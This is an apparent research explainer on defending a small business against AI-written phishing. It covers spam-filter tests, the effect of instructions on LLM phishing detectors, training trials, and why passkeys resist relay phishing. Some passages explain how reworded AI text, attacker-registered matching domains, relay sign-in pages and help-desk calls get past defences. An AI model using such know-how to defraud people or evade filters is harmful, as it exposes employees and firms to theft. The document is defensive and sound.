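Răileanu and Luca did not record which messages AI had written. AI-written phishing was common by 2026, so the spam probably included plenty of it, and the high scores suggest that fluent text alone does not get mass phishing past a good filter. But the spam came from three bulk suppliers, which are unlikely to capture many messages tailored to a named accounts clerk. The phishing category also covered only messages with malicious links, so the test provides little evidence on whether filters catch fraud that asks for a payment by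 email instead of using a link.

The results may also make the market look better than it is, because about half the products tested do not appear in the report. Their makers chose private testing. Scores can also change between rounds. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026) from March reports that Coro Email Security caught 92.8 per cent of spam, compared with 99.9 per cent in the next round, in May.

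These results do not measure how well filters use correspondence history, because the products had not processed the test recipients' past mail. That layer of filtering is the most relevant to the furniture maker, but there is little independent evidence on it.

### One flagged email in 3,949

In the Braunschweig experiment by Czybik and colleagues, which did use tailored messages, the university's filters flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails. But the university had put the sending server on the spam filter's whitelist, a list of senders whose mail the filter lets through. If the whitelist covered all 3,949 emails, the result doesn't measure how well the filter detects phishing.

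The two statements are compatible if the researchers tested the filter separately, without the whitelist. The phrase "when exposed to our attacks" suggests this, and so does the number of emails, since 3,949 matches neither the 6,929 emails delivered in the experiment nor the 3,276 spear-phishing emails among them. The filter may instead have classified the emails during the experiment, with the whitelist then overriding the results. Czybik and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the figure, so it is weak evidence about filters in general.

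Even without the whitelist, the test would have been harder for the filter than a real attack, because the links led to a harmless training page where a link scanner would find nothing malicious. A criminal's link would have to lead to a page that collects passwords or delivers malicious software.

Czybik and colleagues say that the sender names could have been a reliable signal for a filter. The model wrote a different text for each person but chose the sender from only twelve invented identities, so each identity was used to email about 280 people on average. A fraudster can create more identities, but setting up each new domain takes money and effort, whereas rewriting the text costs almost nothing.

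### Detectors that rely on the text

Filters that depend mainly on wording tend to perform worse against AI-written messages. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that the vocabulary of AI-written phishing was closer to that of legitimate email than the vocabulary of older phishing was. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an experiment in which Gmail's spam filter, Proofpoint and the open-source filter SpamAssassin detected substantially fewer phishing messages after a language model reworded them.

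Chen and colleagues tested ten detectors, five from universities and five from industry, on public collections of human-written and AI-written messages. They scored each detector on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Nine of the ten did worse on the AI-written messages. SecureNet, the best detector on human-written text, fell from 0.78 to 0.53. Email Agent, the exception, rose from 0.22 to 0.27, which is still poor.

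The two collections differed in more than authorship, so AI may not have caused the whole drop. A more controlled comparison used the same instructions throughout and changed only the model that wrote the phishing messages. SecureNet caught 7.4 per cent of the messages written by DeepSeek, while another detector, XGBoost, caught 87.8 per cent. A detector that works well against one model's writing can therefore fail against another's, and attackers can choose from many open-weight models.

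Chen and colleagues also compared phishing messages that both SecureNet and an industrial detector, PhishingV3, caught with those that only SecureNet caught. The messages that PhishingV3 missed were less likely to express urgency, mention a login or account, or ask for information. A conversational style made no clear difference. PhishingV3 seems to have relied on open pressure and explicit requests, which a patient fraudster can leave out of the first message.

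Most of these tests used only the text of the messages. A working mail filter also uses the sender's technical details and the reputation of the links, so it would not necessarily show the same drop.

### Language models as detectors

A defender can use a language model to judge whether each message is phishing. Heiding and colleagues found that models did this much better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked what its intention was. Their main test set contained 363 phishing emails but only 18 legitimate ones, so misclassifying one legitimate email would raise the false positive rate by more than five percentage points.

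*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) reports a much larger test, PhishNChips, in which 11 models decided whether to follow or block the link in each of 2,000 synthetic emails. Each model judged every email under ten different sets of standing instructions, for a total of 220,000 judgements. Half the emails were phishing, with links taken from lists of real phishing sites.

The instructions often mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-4o mini missed less than 1 per cent of phishing emails when told to put security first, but 97 per cent when told to handle email efficiently for a busy boss. The table gives averages across all 11 models.

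| Instructions to the model | Phishing missed | Legitimate email blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance safety and productivity | 30% | 30% |
| Treat shared documents and updates as routine | 37% | 32% |
| Be helpful and avoid restrictions | 40% | 36% |
| Classify the link, with no further guidance | 43% | 23% |
| Work efficiently | 55% | 26% |

None of these would make a usable filter. The cautious instructions caught most phishing largely by flagging email indiscriminately, and they blocked more than half of the legitimate email.

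More specific instructions worked far better. When told to check mainly whether the link's domain matched the sender's, GPT-4o mini caught 93.7 per cent of the phishing emails and blocked 3.8 per cent of the legitimate ones. This is the study's headline result, but two other models did about as well with similar instructions: GPT-5.2 caught 93.4 per cent with 2.0 per cent false positives, and Grok 4.1 Fast caught 96.7 per cent with 5.0 per cent. Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model, caught 85.5 per cent with 1.9 per cent false positives. Open weights can help defenders too, since a firm could run such a model on its own hardware without sending staff email to an outside company.

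### Trusted signals that attackers can copy

The matching-domain rule works because many phishing emails come from one domain and link to another. A fraudster can satisfy it by registering one domain, for about $10 a year, and using it for both the sender's address and the link. The test included 73 emails of this kind. GPT-4o mini caught only 30.1 per cent of them under the matching-domain instructions, and the average across all models was 43.1 per cent.

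Given only the basic task, the models caught an average of 81.2 per cent of the same 73 emails. The specific instruction made them worse at spotting this attack, apparently because they gave too much weight to matching domains. Grok, for example, identified an unusual path in one link but classified the email as legitimate because the domains matched.

The rule also blocks legitimate emails. In PhishNChips, the sender and link domains matched in 98.4 per cent of the legitimate emails, but people in real offices constantly share documents and meeting links hosted by other companies. When Litvak tested 100 extra legitimate emails whose domains did not match, GPT-4o mini blocked 72 per cent of them and Grok blocked 89 per cent. The 3.8 per cent false positive rate would therefore probably be much higher in an ordinary office.

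Litvak then told the models that they could still block an email with matching domains if something else looked wrong. GPT-4o mini's catch rate on the 73 emails rose to 76.7 per cent, and its false positive rate rose to 8.2 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 95.9 per cent under the same instructions but blocked 67.6 per cent of legitimate email. A firm that used another firm's instructions with a different model could get very different results.

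Better instructions cannot supply facts that are missing from the message. GPT-4o mini described one attacker-registered domain as "established" based only on its name, because it had no registration record to check. Litvak suggests giving the model the domain's age, lists of known threats and the organisation's approved senders, but did not test this. PhishNChips also left out SPF and DKIM results and any history between the correspondents. Newer models may judge the text better, but they would still need this outside information.

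### Most alerts are false when phishing is rare

Half the emails in PhishNChips were phishing. The share in a real inbox is far smaller, so a larger share of alerts would be false. Suppose a firm receives 100,000 emails, of which 100 are phishing. A detector that catches 93.7 per cent of phishing emails and wrongly flags 3.8 per cent of legitimate ones would flag about 94 phishing emails and 3,800 legitimate ones. Only about 2 per cent of its alerts would be real.

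If p is the share of emails that are phishing, r the share of phishing caught and f the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is p × r ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f). When p is very small, f matters much more than r. The next table keeps r at 93.7 per cent and changes only f.

| False positive rate | Legitimate emails flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | About 3,800 | 2% |
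| 1% | About 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.1% | About 100 | 48% |
| 0.01% | About 10 | 90% |

If each of the furniture maker's sixty staff received 40 emails a day, the firm would receive 100,000 in about two working months. At a false positive rate of 3.8 per cent, the detector would raise around 90 false alarms a day and two real ones. Staff would soon learn to ignore the warnings, or the firm would switch the detector off.

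Nine of the eleven products in Virus Bulletin's test made no mistakes on 1,177 legitimate messages, but that sample is too small to show that they are accurate enough for everyday use. A filter with an actual false positive rate of 0.25 per cent would still have about a one in twenty chance of a perfect score. In every 100,000 emails, it would flag about 250 legitimate ones and at most 100 phishing ones. A proper test needs tens of thousands of legitimate messages.

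Combining layers of filtering reduces false alarms. Suppose that checks on the sender and the links narrow the 100,000 emails to 1,000 suspicious ones, including 80 of the 100 attacks. A language model with the same error rates would then flag about 75 attacks and 35 legitimate emails, so about two-thirds of its alerts would be real. This calculation is optimistic, because a legitimate email flagged by one layer is more likely to be flagged by the next. The first checks also miss 20 attacks, which never reach the model.

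The acceptable false positive rate depends on what the filter does with the messages it flags. Deleting a genuine invoice does more harm than putting a short warning above it, which takes a few seconds to read. A firm could apply a sensitive detector only to emails that ask for a change of bank details, which are rare enough for someone to check each one.

### Why detecting AI authorship is the wrong aim

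A filter that instead tried to detect whether AI wrote a message would be a poor guide to fraud. Honest people also use AI to write invoices, translate letters and correct their grammar, and fraudsters can still write messages without it.

Even a perfect AI-text detector would hardly help filters identify phishing. Chen and colleagues cite an industry report in which 82.6 per cent of phishing emails showed signs of AI use. If that figure is right and AI also helps to write half of all legitimate email (an invented share), then in 100,000 emails that include 100 phishing emails, the detector would flag about 83 phishing emails and 49,950 legitimate ones. Only about one flagged message in 600 would be phishing, compared with one in 1,000 for email as a whole.

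AI can also make honest messages look more like phishing. Chen and colleagues scored messages for persuasive techniques such as appeals to authority and attempts to be liked. In human-written text, phishing scored higher than legitimate email on every combination of techniques they report. In AI-written text, that difference largely disappeared, partly because AI made legitimate messages more persuasive too. A filter that treated polished, persuasive writing as a warning sign would penalise people who use AI to write in a second language.

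Watermarks have a different weakness. A watermark is a hidden pattern that the software running a model adds to its text, for example by slightly favouring certain words according to a secret key. Anyone with the key can test whether a text came from that model. In a related method that Chen and colleagues describe, the model attaches a hidden tag to its output when a request looks like phishing, so the service can block the text before delivering it.

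Both methods work only if whoever runs the model cooperates. A company that hosts a model can apply them to every customer's messages, but someone running a local model can leave the watermarking software out. If the developer has trained the model itself to add a pattern or tag, further training may remove that behaviour, much as it removes refusals. A missing watermark is therefore not evidence that a message is safe, or even that a person wrote it.

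## Does training people to spot phishing help?

Training people to spot phishing usually makes little difference to how often they click on phishing links. In controlled trials, the effect ranges from a small reduction in clicks to an increase. Even if training reduced clicks a lot, an attacker who wrote to a whole office would still have a good chance of fooling someone. Teaching staff to report suspicious messages quickly looks more promising, because one person's report can protect colleagues.

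### How employers train their staff

Many employers give staff a yearly course, usually some videos and a quiz. Many also send them simulated phishing emails, and anyone who clicks sees a short lesson on how to recognise real ones. Some add a button to the email program that forwards suspicious messages to the security team.

Regulation is one reason training is so common. Rozema and Davis (2025) note in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* that US health privacy rules require security awareness training, and that other laws and industry standards encourage or require it. An employer may therefore have to run a course whether or not it reduces fraud.

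### The trial at UC San Diego Health

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) studied yearly courses and simulated phishing among 19,789 employees of a large US healthcare organisation. Every employee received one simulated phishing email in each of eight months in 2023.

The organisation randomly divided staff into five groups of about 3,950. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw a page of tips or an interactive exercise, and each came in a general version and a version about the email they had just clicked on.

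Averaged across the ten emails in the trial, 13.8 per cent of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0 per cent of the training groups. This difference of 1.7 percentage points (before rounding) is statistically clear but small. The choice of email mattered far more. Of the people who received a message about resetting an Outlook password, 1.8 per cent clicked, compared with 30.8 per cent for one about holiday policy. By the eighth month, 56 per cent of all staff had clicked at least once.

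People spent little time on the lessons. They closed the page immediately on 37 to 51 per cent of visits, depending on the type of lesson. More than half of all visits lasted under ten seconds and more than three-quarters under a minute, and people completed only 24 per cent of the lessons. Most staff saw no lesson in a typical month, because only about one in ten clicked.

People who finished an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of later clicking a phishing link than those who received the exercise but did not finish it. They may already have been more careful. But finishing a page of tips brought no similar benefit, which Ho and colleagues take as some evidence that the exercise itself helped.

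Every employee had to take the yearly course, so there was no control group. Ho and colleagues compared people by how long ago they had completed it and found that those who had finished within the past month clicked phishing links about as often as those who were overdue. This comparison would miss a benefit that never faded, but earlier studies found that knowledge from such courses fades within months.

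### Why some studies report much better results

KnowBe4 (2025), which sells training, reports that the share of employees who fall for simulated phishing drops from 33.1 per cent to 4.1 per cent after a year of its programme. According to Manufacturing Business Technology's *Research Finds Training Produces Huge Reductions in Phishing Attack Success*, the analysis covered 14.5 million people at more than 60,000 organisations. It compared results before and after training, and the article mentions no untrained group.

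Without such a group, it is hard to separate the effect of training from the difficulty of the emails. Rozema and Davis point out that an employer can get a low click rate by sending emails that are easy to spot. The people tested after a year may also differ from those tested at the start, because staff and customers come and go.

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies for a year. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short lesson before resuming work. The monthly failure rate fell from 8.5 per cent in January to an average of 4.2 per cent in the last quarter. But this study had no untrained group either, and its emails varied widely in how often they fooled people. A fake notification from the office software Jira fooled 36 per cent of recipients, while a fake DHL delivery notice fooled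 nobody.

About 70 per cent of the people who fell for one email never fell for another. Tóth and colleagues credit the lessons, but many people avoid a second mistake without any lesson. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, sent three simulated phishing emails to each of 4,554 employees of a company in Switzerland. In the control group, which received no feedback, 68 per cent of those who submitted login details once did not do so again, although they had at most two more chances.

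The same trial suggests that a reminder matters more than a lesson. Among people who submitted login details at least once, 10 of the 127 who received no feedback did so all three times, compared with 1 of the 151 who were shown a lesson and 2 of the 136 who were emailed a warning that another mistake would mean compulsory training. These numbers are small. The warning email also went to the employee's manager, so fear of consequences may have contributed. Compulsory lessons for people who had failed twice brought no significant improvement.

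Two larger trials found no overall benefit. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, followed 14,773 employees for 15 months and showed a voluntary lesson to half of those who fell for an email. The group shown lessons performed 2,730 dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, while the other group performed 2,155. In a later survey, 43 per cent of those who remembered the lesson page said it had made them feel safe. Some may have thought the company had protected them from a real attack.

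Rozema and Davis sent a single simulated phishing email to 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm, most of whom had already taken a training course. The click rate was 10.5 per cent with training and 9.8 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The untrained group had only 462 people, so the trial could have missed a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego Health.

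Laboratory studies of training tend to have more favourable results. Ho and colleagues suggest this is likely because volunteers have agreed to spend time on the material, about 15 minutes in one study, whereas an employee who has just clicked on an email wants to get back to work.

### One success among fifty people

Suppose an attacker writes to 50 employees and needs only one of them to click. If each clicks independently with probability p, the chance of at least one click is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>50</sup>.

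| Click rate | Average number of clicks | Chance of at least one click |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8% (untrained staff at UC San Diego Health) | 6.9 | 99.9% |
| 12.0% (trained staff there) | 6.0 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 5.0 | 99.5% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 1% | 0.5 | 39% |

Training like that in the UC San Diego Health trial would prevent about one click in seven or eight but would hardly change the attacker's chance of getting at least one. To cut that chance to 10 per cent, the employer would need a click rate of about 0.2 per cent. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) gives a median click rate of 1.4 per cent for simulated phishing emails. At that rate, the attacker's chance would be about 50 per cent.

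A message that convinces one person is likely to convince others in the same office, so clicks are not independent. If half of an attacker's messages had a click rate of 1 per cent and the other half 9 per cent, the average would still be 5 per cent, but the chance that a given message gets at least one click would fall from 92 to about 69 per cent. Colleagues who warn each other would reduce that chance further.

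People who click a phishing link also don't always give up their login details. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated campaigns at a large US university, in which 12.5 per cent of recipients clicked. In the campaigns that tested whether people would submit login details, only 3.0 per cent did. Even at that rate, an attacker who wrote to 50 people would have a 78 per cent chance of obtaining at least one person's details.

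The calculation applies when an attacker can use any employee's account. A fraudster who wants the furniture maker to change a supplier's bank details has to fool the accounts clerk, so the clerk's behaviour matters more than the average across the office.

### Which warning signs AI has weakened

Much training teaches people to look for bad spelling, generic greetings and crude urgency, all of which a language model can remove. In Tóth and colleagues' study, urgency and appeals to authority were not meaningfully linked to an email's success. Appeals to helpfulness and messages that seemed to come from inside the company did slightly better than others.

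Rozema and Davis rated their emails on the Phish Scale, a US government method for judging how hard a phishing email is to spot. The click rate was 7.0 per cent for emails with many visible flaws and little relevance to the firm, and 15.0 per cent for those with few flaws and high relevance. AI makes the second kind easier to produce, and Rozema and Davis question whether the scale will remain useful for AI-written phishing.

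The remaining warning signs are in the request itself, such as an unusual action, a payment to a new account, or pressure to skip a procedure that might expose the fraud. Francia and colleagues note that an AI-written pretext still has to fit the recipient's work and relationships. An employee who knows how the firm normally pays its suppliers can notice a poor fit even when the email is well written.

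New staff lack that knowledge, which may partly explain why, during hiring periods in Tóth and colleagues' study, they made up about 25 per cent of those who fell for the emails but less than 10 per cent of the workforce. They had also had less training, and the figures do not show whether that or the lack of knowledge mattered more.

Czybik and colleagues recommend including personalised phishing in training, though they did not test whether this helps. In the university campaigns, Hydari and colleagues found that people who had clicked tended to click again. Lesson pages that marked the clues in an email slightly increased this tendency, while pages that encouraged reporting largely removed it. There were only 17 campaigns, so other differences between the pages could explain these results.

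### Reporting a message before others click

When someone reports a phishing message, the security team can delete it from other inboxes and block its link, which can protect people who have not yet opened it. In the 15-month study, Lain and colleagues gave about 21,000 employees a reporting button. Around 10 per cent of reports of simulated phishing arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimate that if a campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, and one would very probably do so within five minutes.

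In the last five months of the study, employees also used the button to make 918 reports of real phishing emails. The researchers searched for similar messages and linked these reports to 252 large campaigns, with 28,830 emails in total. This is good evidence that staff can detect a campaign early, but the study did not measure how many thefts their reports prevented.

The extra work was manageable. Employees reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the exercise, and about half were harmless. Software sorted most of them, leaving human administrators with about 1.5 a day.

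Reports do not always arrive in time. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 simulated emails that drew both clicks and reports. For nine of them, the first report came before the first click. That lead was typically about 30 minutes, so they suggest an employer would need an automated response to use it.

Suppose the security team deletes a message after 25 of the 50 recipients have dealt with it. At a 10 per cent click rate, the average number of clicks falls from 5 to 2.5, but the chance of at least one is still 93 per cent. Early reporting is therefore better at limiting the damage than at preventing the first click.

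A report from someone who has already clicked is especially valuable, because the employer can change a stolen password before the attacker uses it. Yet in the 15-month study, only 6 per cent of people who had performed a dangerous action and seen no lesson page reported the email immediately. *MORPHEUS* (2025), a review of human factors in cybersecurity, notes that employees who fall for phishing often tell no one, even though colleagues may have received the same attack. Employees who expect punishment have even more reason not to report it.

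Whether training increases reporting is less clear. DomainTools, a security company, quotes a 2025 Verizon report in which people with more recent training reported about 21 per cent of simulated phishing, compared with a base rate of 5 per cent. But in Rozema and Davis's randomised trial, the reporting rate was 9.7 per cent with training and 8.9 per cent without, which is not a clear difference. In the Swiss trial, offering a box of chocolates for correct reports had no observable benefit.

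Reporting also works best when many people receive similar messages. If a model writes a different email to each person, the security team has to find the other emails through features they share, such as the sending domain. If a fraudster writes only to the accounts clerk, nobody else can report the message.

### Practising the procedure

The most useful training for that clerk is probably practice in following a checking procedure. A clerk who confirms every change of bank details through a separate channel does not have to decide whether an email looks genuine. The training can also cover what to say when a supplier or a senior manager insists there is no time to check.

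These trials measured clicks, submitted passwords and reports of phishing, so they do not show how well such practice works. An employer could test it by sending a simulated request to change bank details and recording whether the clerk phones to verify it.

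## Which sign-in methods still hold when someone is fooled?

A passkey still protects an account when a phishing message fools the account's owner, because a fake sign-in page can't get anything from the passkey that works on the real site. Passwords, texted codes and approval prompts don't offer this protection. Even after training, some people will type their details into a convincing page, and Czybik and colleagues recommend technical safeguards that reduce the harm from such mistakes.

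### What a fake sign-in page obtains

Suppose the criminal who targeted the furniture maker wants to get into the timber supplier's mailbox, and one of the supplier's staff follows a link to a fake copy of the company's webmail page. If the mailbox needs only a password, the employee types it in and the criminal can use it until someone changes it.

Multi-factor sign-in requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message. The code expires within minutes and works only once, so a criminal who collects passwords and tries them the next day cannot sign in.

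A fake page can get around this by relaying everything to the real site as the employee types it. The real webmail service receives the password and texts a code to the employee, who is expecting one and enters it on the fake page. The page passes the code on within seconds, while it is still valid, and the service opens a session for the attacker.

Approval prompts fail in a similar way. When the attacker relays the password, the real service sends a prompt to the employee's phone, and the employee approves it because they are trying to sign in. Some apps also make the user enter a number shown on the sign-in screen. This stops push bombing, in which an attacker who already has the password sends prompts until the owner accepts one, but a relaying page can display the number too. CISA's *Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022) therefore ranks number matching above plain prompts but still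 lists it as vulnerable to phishing.

The 2025 sign-in guidelines from NIST, the US government's standards institute, do not count any method that relies on typed codes as phishing-resistant, because nothing ties a typed code to the particular connection the user has open. An impostor can therefore use the code on another connection.

| Sign-in method | What a fake page obtains | Does it work on the real site? | Other ways to attack it |
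|---|---|---|---|
| Password alone | The password | Yes, until someone changes it | Guessing, or trying passwords stolen from other sites |
| Password and texted code | The password and one code | Yes, if the page relays the code in time | Persuading the phone company to move the number to another SIM card |
| Password and approval prompt | The password and approval of the attacker's sign-in | Yes, if the victim approves | Push bombing, unless the app uses number matching |
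| Passkey | No usable answer | No | Weaker fallback methods and account recovery |

Texted codes are still much better than a password alone. Password guessing and the reuse of stolen passwords made up 97 per cent of attacks on sign-ins, while relay phishing made up 0.24 per cent. These are Microsoft figures, cited in a technical paper by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that Bhadauriya (2026) quotes in *The UK’s NCSC made the strongest official case for passkeys*. A second factor, such as a texted code, stops most password guessing and reuse. However, the percentages count attacks, not losses, and a program can guess passwords at enormous volume, so relay phishing may cause far more than 0.24 per cent of the damage. Bhadauriya, writing for a company that sells sign-in software, says relay phishing is growing and often succeeds.

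### How a passkey sign-in works

A passkey, like DKIM for email, uses a private key to sign and a matching public key to check the signature.

1. **Registration.** The employee signs in to the webmail service and chooses to create a passkey. The phone or laptop generates a new key pair for that service alone. It sends the service the public key and stores the private key with a record of the service's domain.
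2. **Challenge.** When the employee next signs in, the service sends the browser a long random number, which it will accept only once. An attacker therefore can't record an old answer and use it again.
3. **Address check.** The browser takes the domain from the page's actual connection and looks for a passkey registered there. A page can request a passkey for its own domain or for a parent domain that the same organisation controls, but not for anyone else's.
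4. **Signature.** The employee unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face or PIN, which the device checks itself. The device then signs the challenge together with the domain. The service uses its stored public key to check the signature, and confirms that the challenge and domain are the right ones.

A fake page on a lookalike domain can fetch a genuine challenge from the real service and pass it to the employee's browser. But the browser looks for a passkey registered to the lookalike domain, finds none and returns no signature. Even if the employee had once created a passkey on the fake site, the device would sign the challenge and the lookalike domain with a different private key from the one it uses for the real site. The real service would reject that answer because its public key doesn't match and the domain is wrong.

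A more persuasive message can only make the employee more likely to open the phishing page. Even a completely convinced employee has no code to type in or read out over the phone. NIST's definition of phishing resistance requires a method to work "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person signing in. The protection is therefore the same whether a person, a closed model or a local model wrote the message.

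People can also sign in on a computer with a passkey on their phone by scanning a code on the computer's screen. An attacker might try to send that code to a victim far away, so the phone and computer must also detect each other over short-range radio.

The address check depends on the certificates that prove a website's identity. An attacker who fraudulently obtained a certificate for the real domain and could also redirect the employee's connection might defeat it, though this takes much more than a well-written email. Because of this weakness, NIST considers methods that tie the signature to the individual connection more secure. The smart cards used by US government staff work this way.

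### Evidence from organisations

Google said in 2018 that it knew of no successful phishing of its employees' work accounts since early 2017, when it began requiring security keys, small hardware devices that work on the same principle as passkeys. That is impressive for a company with more than 85,000 employees, but without a count of earlier takeovers, we can't tell how many the keys prevented.

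Broader evidence is weaker. For *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that develops and promotes the passkey standards, surveyed 1,400 people involved in sign-in decisions at organisations with at least 500 employees. Of the 945 whose organisations had begun introducing passkeys, 32 per cent reported fewer phishing-related incidents. These are respondents' impressions, not counts of stolen accounts, and many of the organisations still let staff sign in with a password.

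Older sign-in methods, such as a password plus an approval on the employee's phone, can fail when the employee is fooled. According to Health-ISAC's *ShinyHunters-Linked Social Engineering and Identity-Targeting Campaign* (2026), attackers linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used phone calls and a lookalike sign-in page to obtain both from an employee of the security company ReliaQuest in August 2026. This briefly gave them access to the dashboard from which staff open their applications, but a separate check that the device was trusted stopped them from going further.

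Attackers have run similar phone campaigns since early January, according to reports from the security company Mandiant cited by NCC-CSIRT (2026), the incident response team of Nigeria's communications regulator. These campaigns threaten any company whose sign-in relies on codes, approval prompts or help-desk resets.

### Official advice and uptake

CISA calls phishing-resistant sign-in the "gold standard" and urges every organisation to adopt it. Firms that cannot move everyone at once can start with email and single sign-on, which lets staff open many applications through one account. CISA also suggests prioritising help-desk staff, system administrators and others whose accounts offer wide access.

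NIST requires applications at the middle of its three security levels to offer a phishing-resistant option, though users may choose another method. It classes codes sent over the telephone network as "restricted", so an organisation that uses them must offer an alternative, explain the risk to users and plan for when the codes are no longer acceptable.

The NCSC previously said it was not ready to recommend passkeys for mass adoption because problems remained. In April 2026, it announced that it would recommend them wherever a service supports them, and two-step verification elsewhere. NCSC's *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in* (2026) describes all traditional multi-factor methods as "inherently phishable".

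Far more people have a passkey than regularly use one. The FIDO Alliance estimates that 5 billion are in use, and 75 per cent of the 11,000 consumers it surveyed had enabled one on at least some accounts. At the large services covered by the *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025), 36 per cent of accounts had a passkey, but only 26 per cent of sign-ins used one.

*Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) gives more recent figures from the password manager Dashlane: passkeys accounted for 28 per cent of logins at Google, 18 per cent at PayPal, 17 per cent at Amazon and 8 per cent at eBay. Dashlane's customers choose to pay attention to their passwords, so the rates for the general public may be lower.

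Workplaces show the same gap. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, 68 per cent of organisations were using, introducing or testing passkeys for staff, but 57 per cent said their employees still mainly signed in with a phishable method. Even among security professionals, 43 per cent still use passwords to log in to work, according to a Yubico and Okta survey described in *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026).

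### Ways around a passkey

A passkey doesn't stop a fraudulent payment request that doesn't involve a stolen account, and an attacker who does want the account can look for a less secure way into it.

The simplest is a fallback method. If the supplier's webmail accepts either a passkey or a password with a texted code, a relaying page can steer the employee towards the code. In a paper quoted by Bhadauriya, the NCSC expects these downgrade attacks to increase as more people use passkeys. Services can prevent them by turning off the phishable methods once each person has two passkeys on separate devices, or a passkey and a spare security key. Few have done this, although Muncaster reports that the company behind Yahoo Japan has set a spring 2027 deadline for users to switch.

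Account recovery can undo the protection too. If a service replaces a lost passkey by emailing a link, anyone who controls the mailbox can take over the account. The mailbox therefore needs phishing-resistant sign-in first, and the services that depend on it should delay recovery and alert the owner through every contact method they have on file. In the FIDO Alliance's survey, 89 per cent of organisations were confident that they could restore access after an employee lost a passkey, but this does not show that they were confident of turning away an impostor.

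Many passkeys synchronise between a person's devices through an Apple, Google or Microsoft account, so a thief who takes over that account may gain the passkeys stored in it. The NCSC found in 2025 that all three companies required a second factor and let people sign in to the account itself with a passkey, but several independent password managers did not require a second factor. Employers can choose a password manager that does, and can give administrators security keys whose private keys cannot be copied.

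Malicious software on a user's laptop can also steal a session by copying the cookie that keeps the user signed in. The thief can then use the account without a passkey. Iru, which sells device-management software, lists session theft among the gaps that passkeys close. Passkeys do stop a relaying page that imitates the sign-in to capture the session, but they don't stop software from stealing the cookie afterwards. Shorter sessions help, as does asking for the passkey again before anyone changes a sign-in method or sets up mail forwarding. Some services can also tie a session to one device, so that a copied cookie is useless elsewhere.

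Finally, a user can give a malicious application access to the account. Many online services let people connect other software, such as a calendar tool that reads their email. A fraudster can offer a harmless-looking application and persuade an employee to approve it on the real service's page. A passkey does not prevent this, because the employee is signing in at the genuine address. The application then has its own access, which may survive a change of password. An employer can block applications that an administrator has not approved. NHI Mgmt Group, which publishes guidance on access by software, also recommends keeping a list of existing approvals and reviewing them.

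### Calls to the help desk

Part of a help desk's job is to let people back into their accounts, and an impostor can exploit this. The impostor calls, claims to be an employee who has lost their phone, and asks the desk to reset the account's sign-in methods. If the desk agrees, the impostor can register a new device and sign in normally.

BleepingComputer reported that Okta, which manages sign-in for other businesses, had warned that callers were trying this at its US customers to get into highly privileged accounts. Okta recommended phishing-resistant sign-in for administrators. That protects them from fake pages, but it can't protect an account after the help desk has replaced the owner's passkey with the caller's.

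A 2026 breach of ADT, a US home security company, began with a phone call to a help desk, according to *IAM & Security Weekly Briefing* (2026), a digest of news reports. The attackers, again linked to ShinyHunters, took over an Okta single sign-on account and copied 5.5 million customer records from Salesforce, a system for managing customer information. They did not need a previously unknown software flaw, according to the digest.

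The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) advises organisations to restrict and monitor resets, recovery and the registration of new devices, with stronger identity checks and a separate approval. It also recommends checking through a separate channel when a request arrives by phone or chat. Ringing the employee's usual number may not work if the phone really is missing, or if a fraudster has moved the number to another SIM card. The help desk could instead ask the employee's manager to confirm the request by video or in person, using contact details from the staff directory. Recognising the caller's voice is not enough, and NIST's guidelines prohibit voice comparison as a biometric sign-in check.

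Fraudsters also call employees while posing as help-desk staff. *Vishing* (2026), from the US non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), describes such attacks on state and local government bodies in the first eight months of 2026, and attributes the trend partly to AI lowering the cost of the calls. The Canadian advice is to teach employees that real IT staff should never ask for passwords or codes. An employee who is asked for one can then hang up and call the help desk on its published number.

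### Limiting the damage from one lost account

An employer should assume that an attacker will eventually get into somebody's account. Under the principle of least privilege, each account has only the access its owner needs. At the timber supplier, a sales assistant might need to look up individual customers but not download the whole list. If the system allowed that account to open only 100 records an hour, an intruder discovered after three hours could have copied at most 300.

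Least privilege is especially important with single sign-on, which lets a firm protect many applications with one strong sign-in. The NCSC recommends single sign-on for businesses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Backs Passkeys, Hailing a New Era of Sign-in*. But someone who takes over a single sign-on account may be able to open all the applications behind it, as the ADT breach shows. The attack on ReliaQuest caused less damage because a valid session was not enough to open the company's internal applications.

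Separating networks limits how far an intruder can move between machines. The furniture maker could keep its cutting machines and backup files on networks that an office laptop cannot reach. Administrators need further separation because their accounts can change everyone else's access. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends giving them dedicated computers for administrative work, with no web browsing or email. If an administrator then opens a malicious attachment, it runs on an ordinary office machine.

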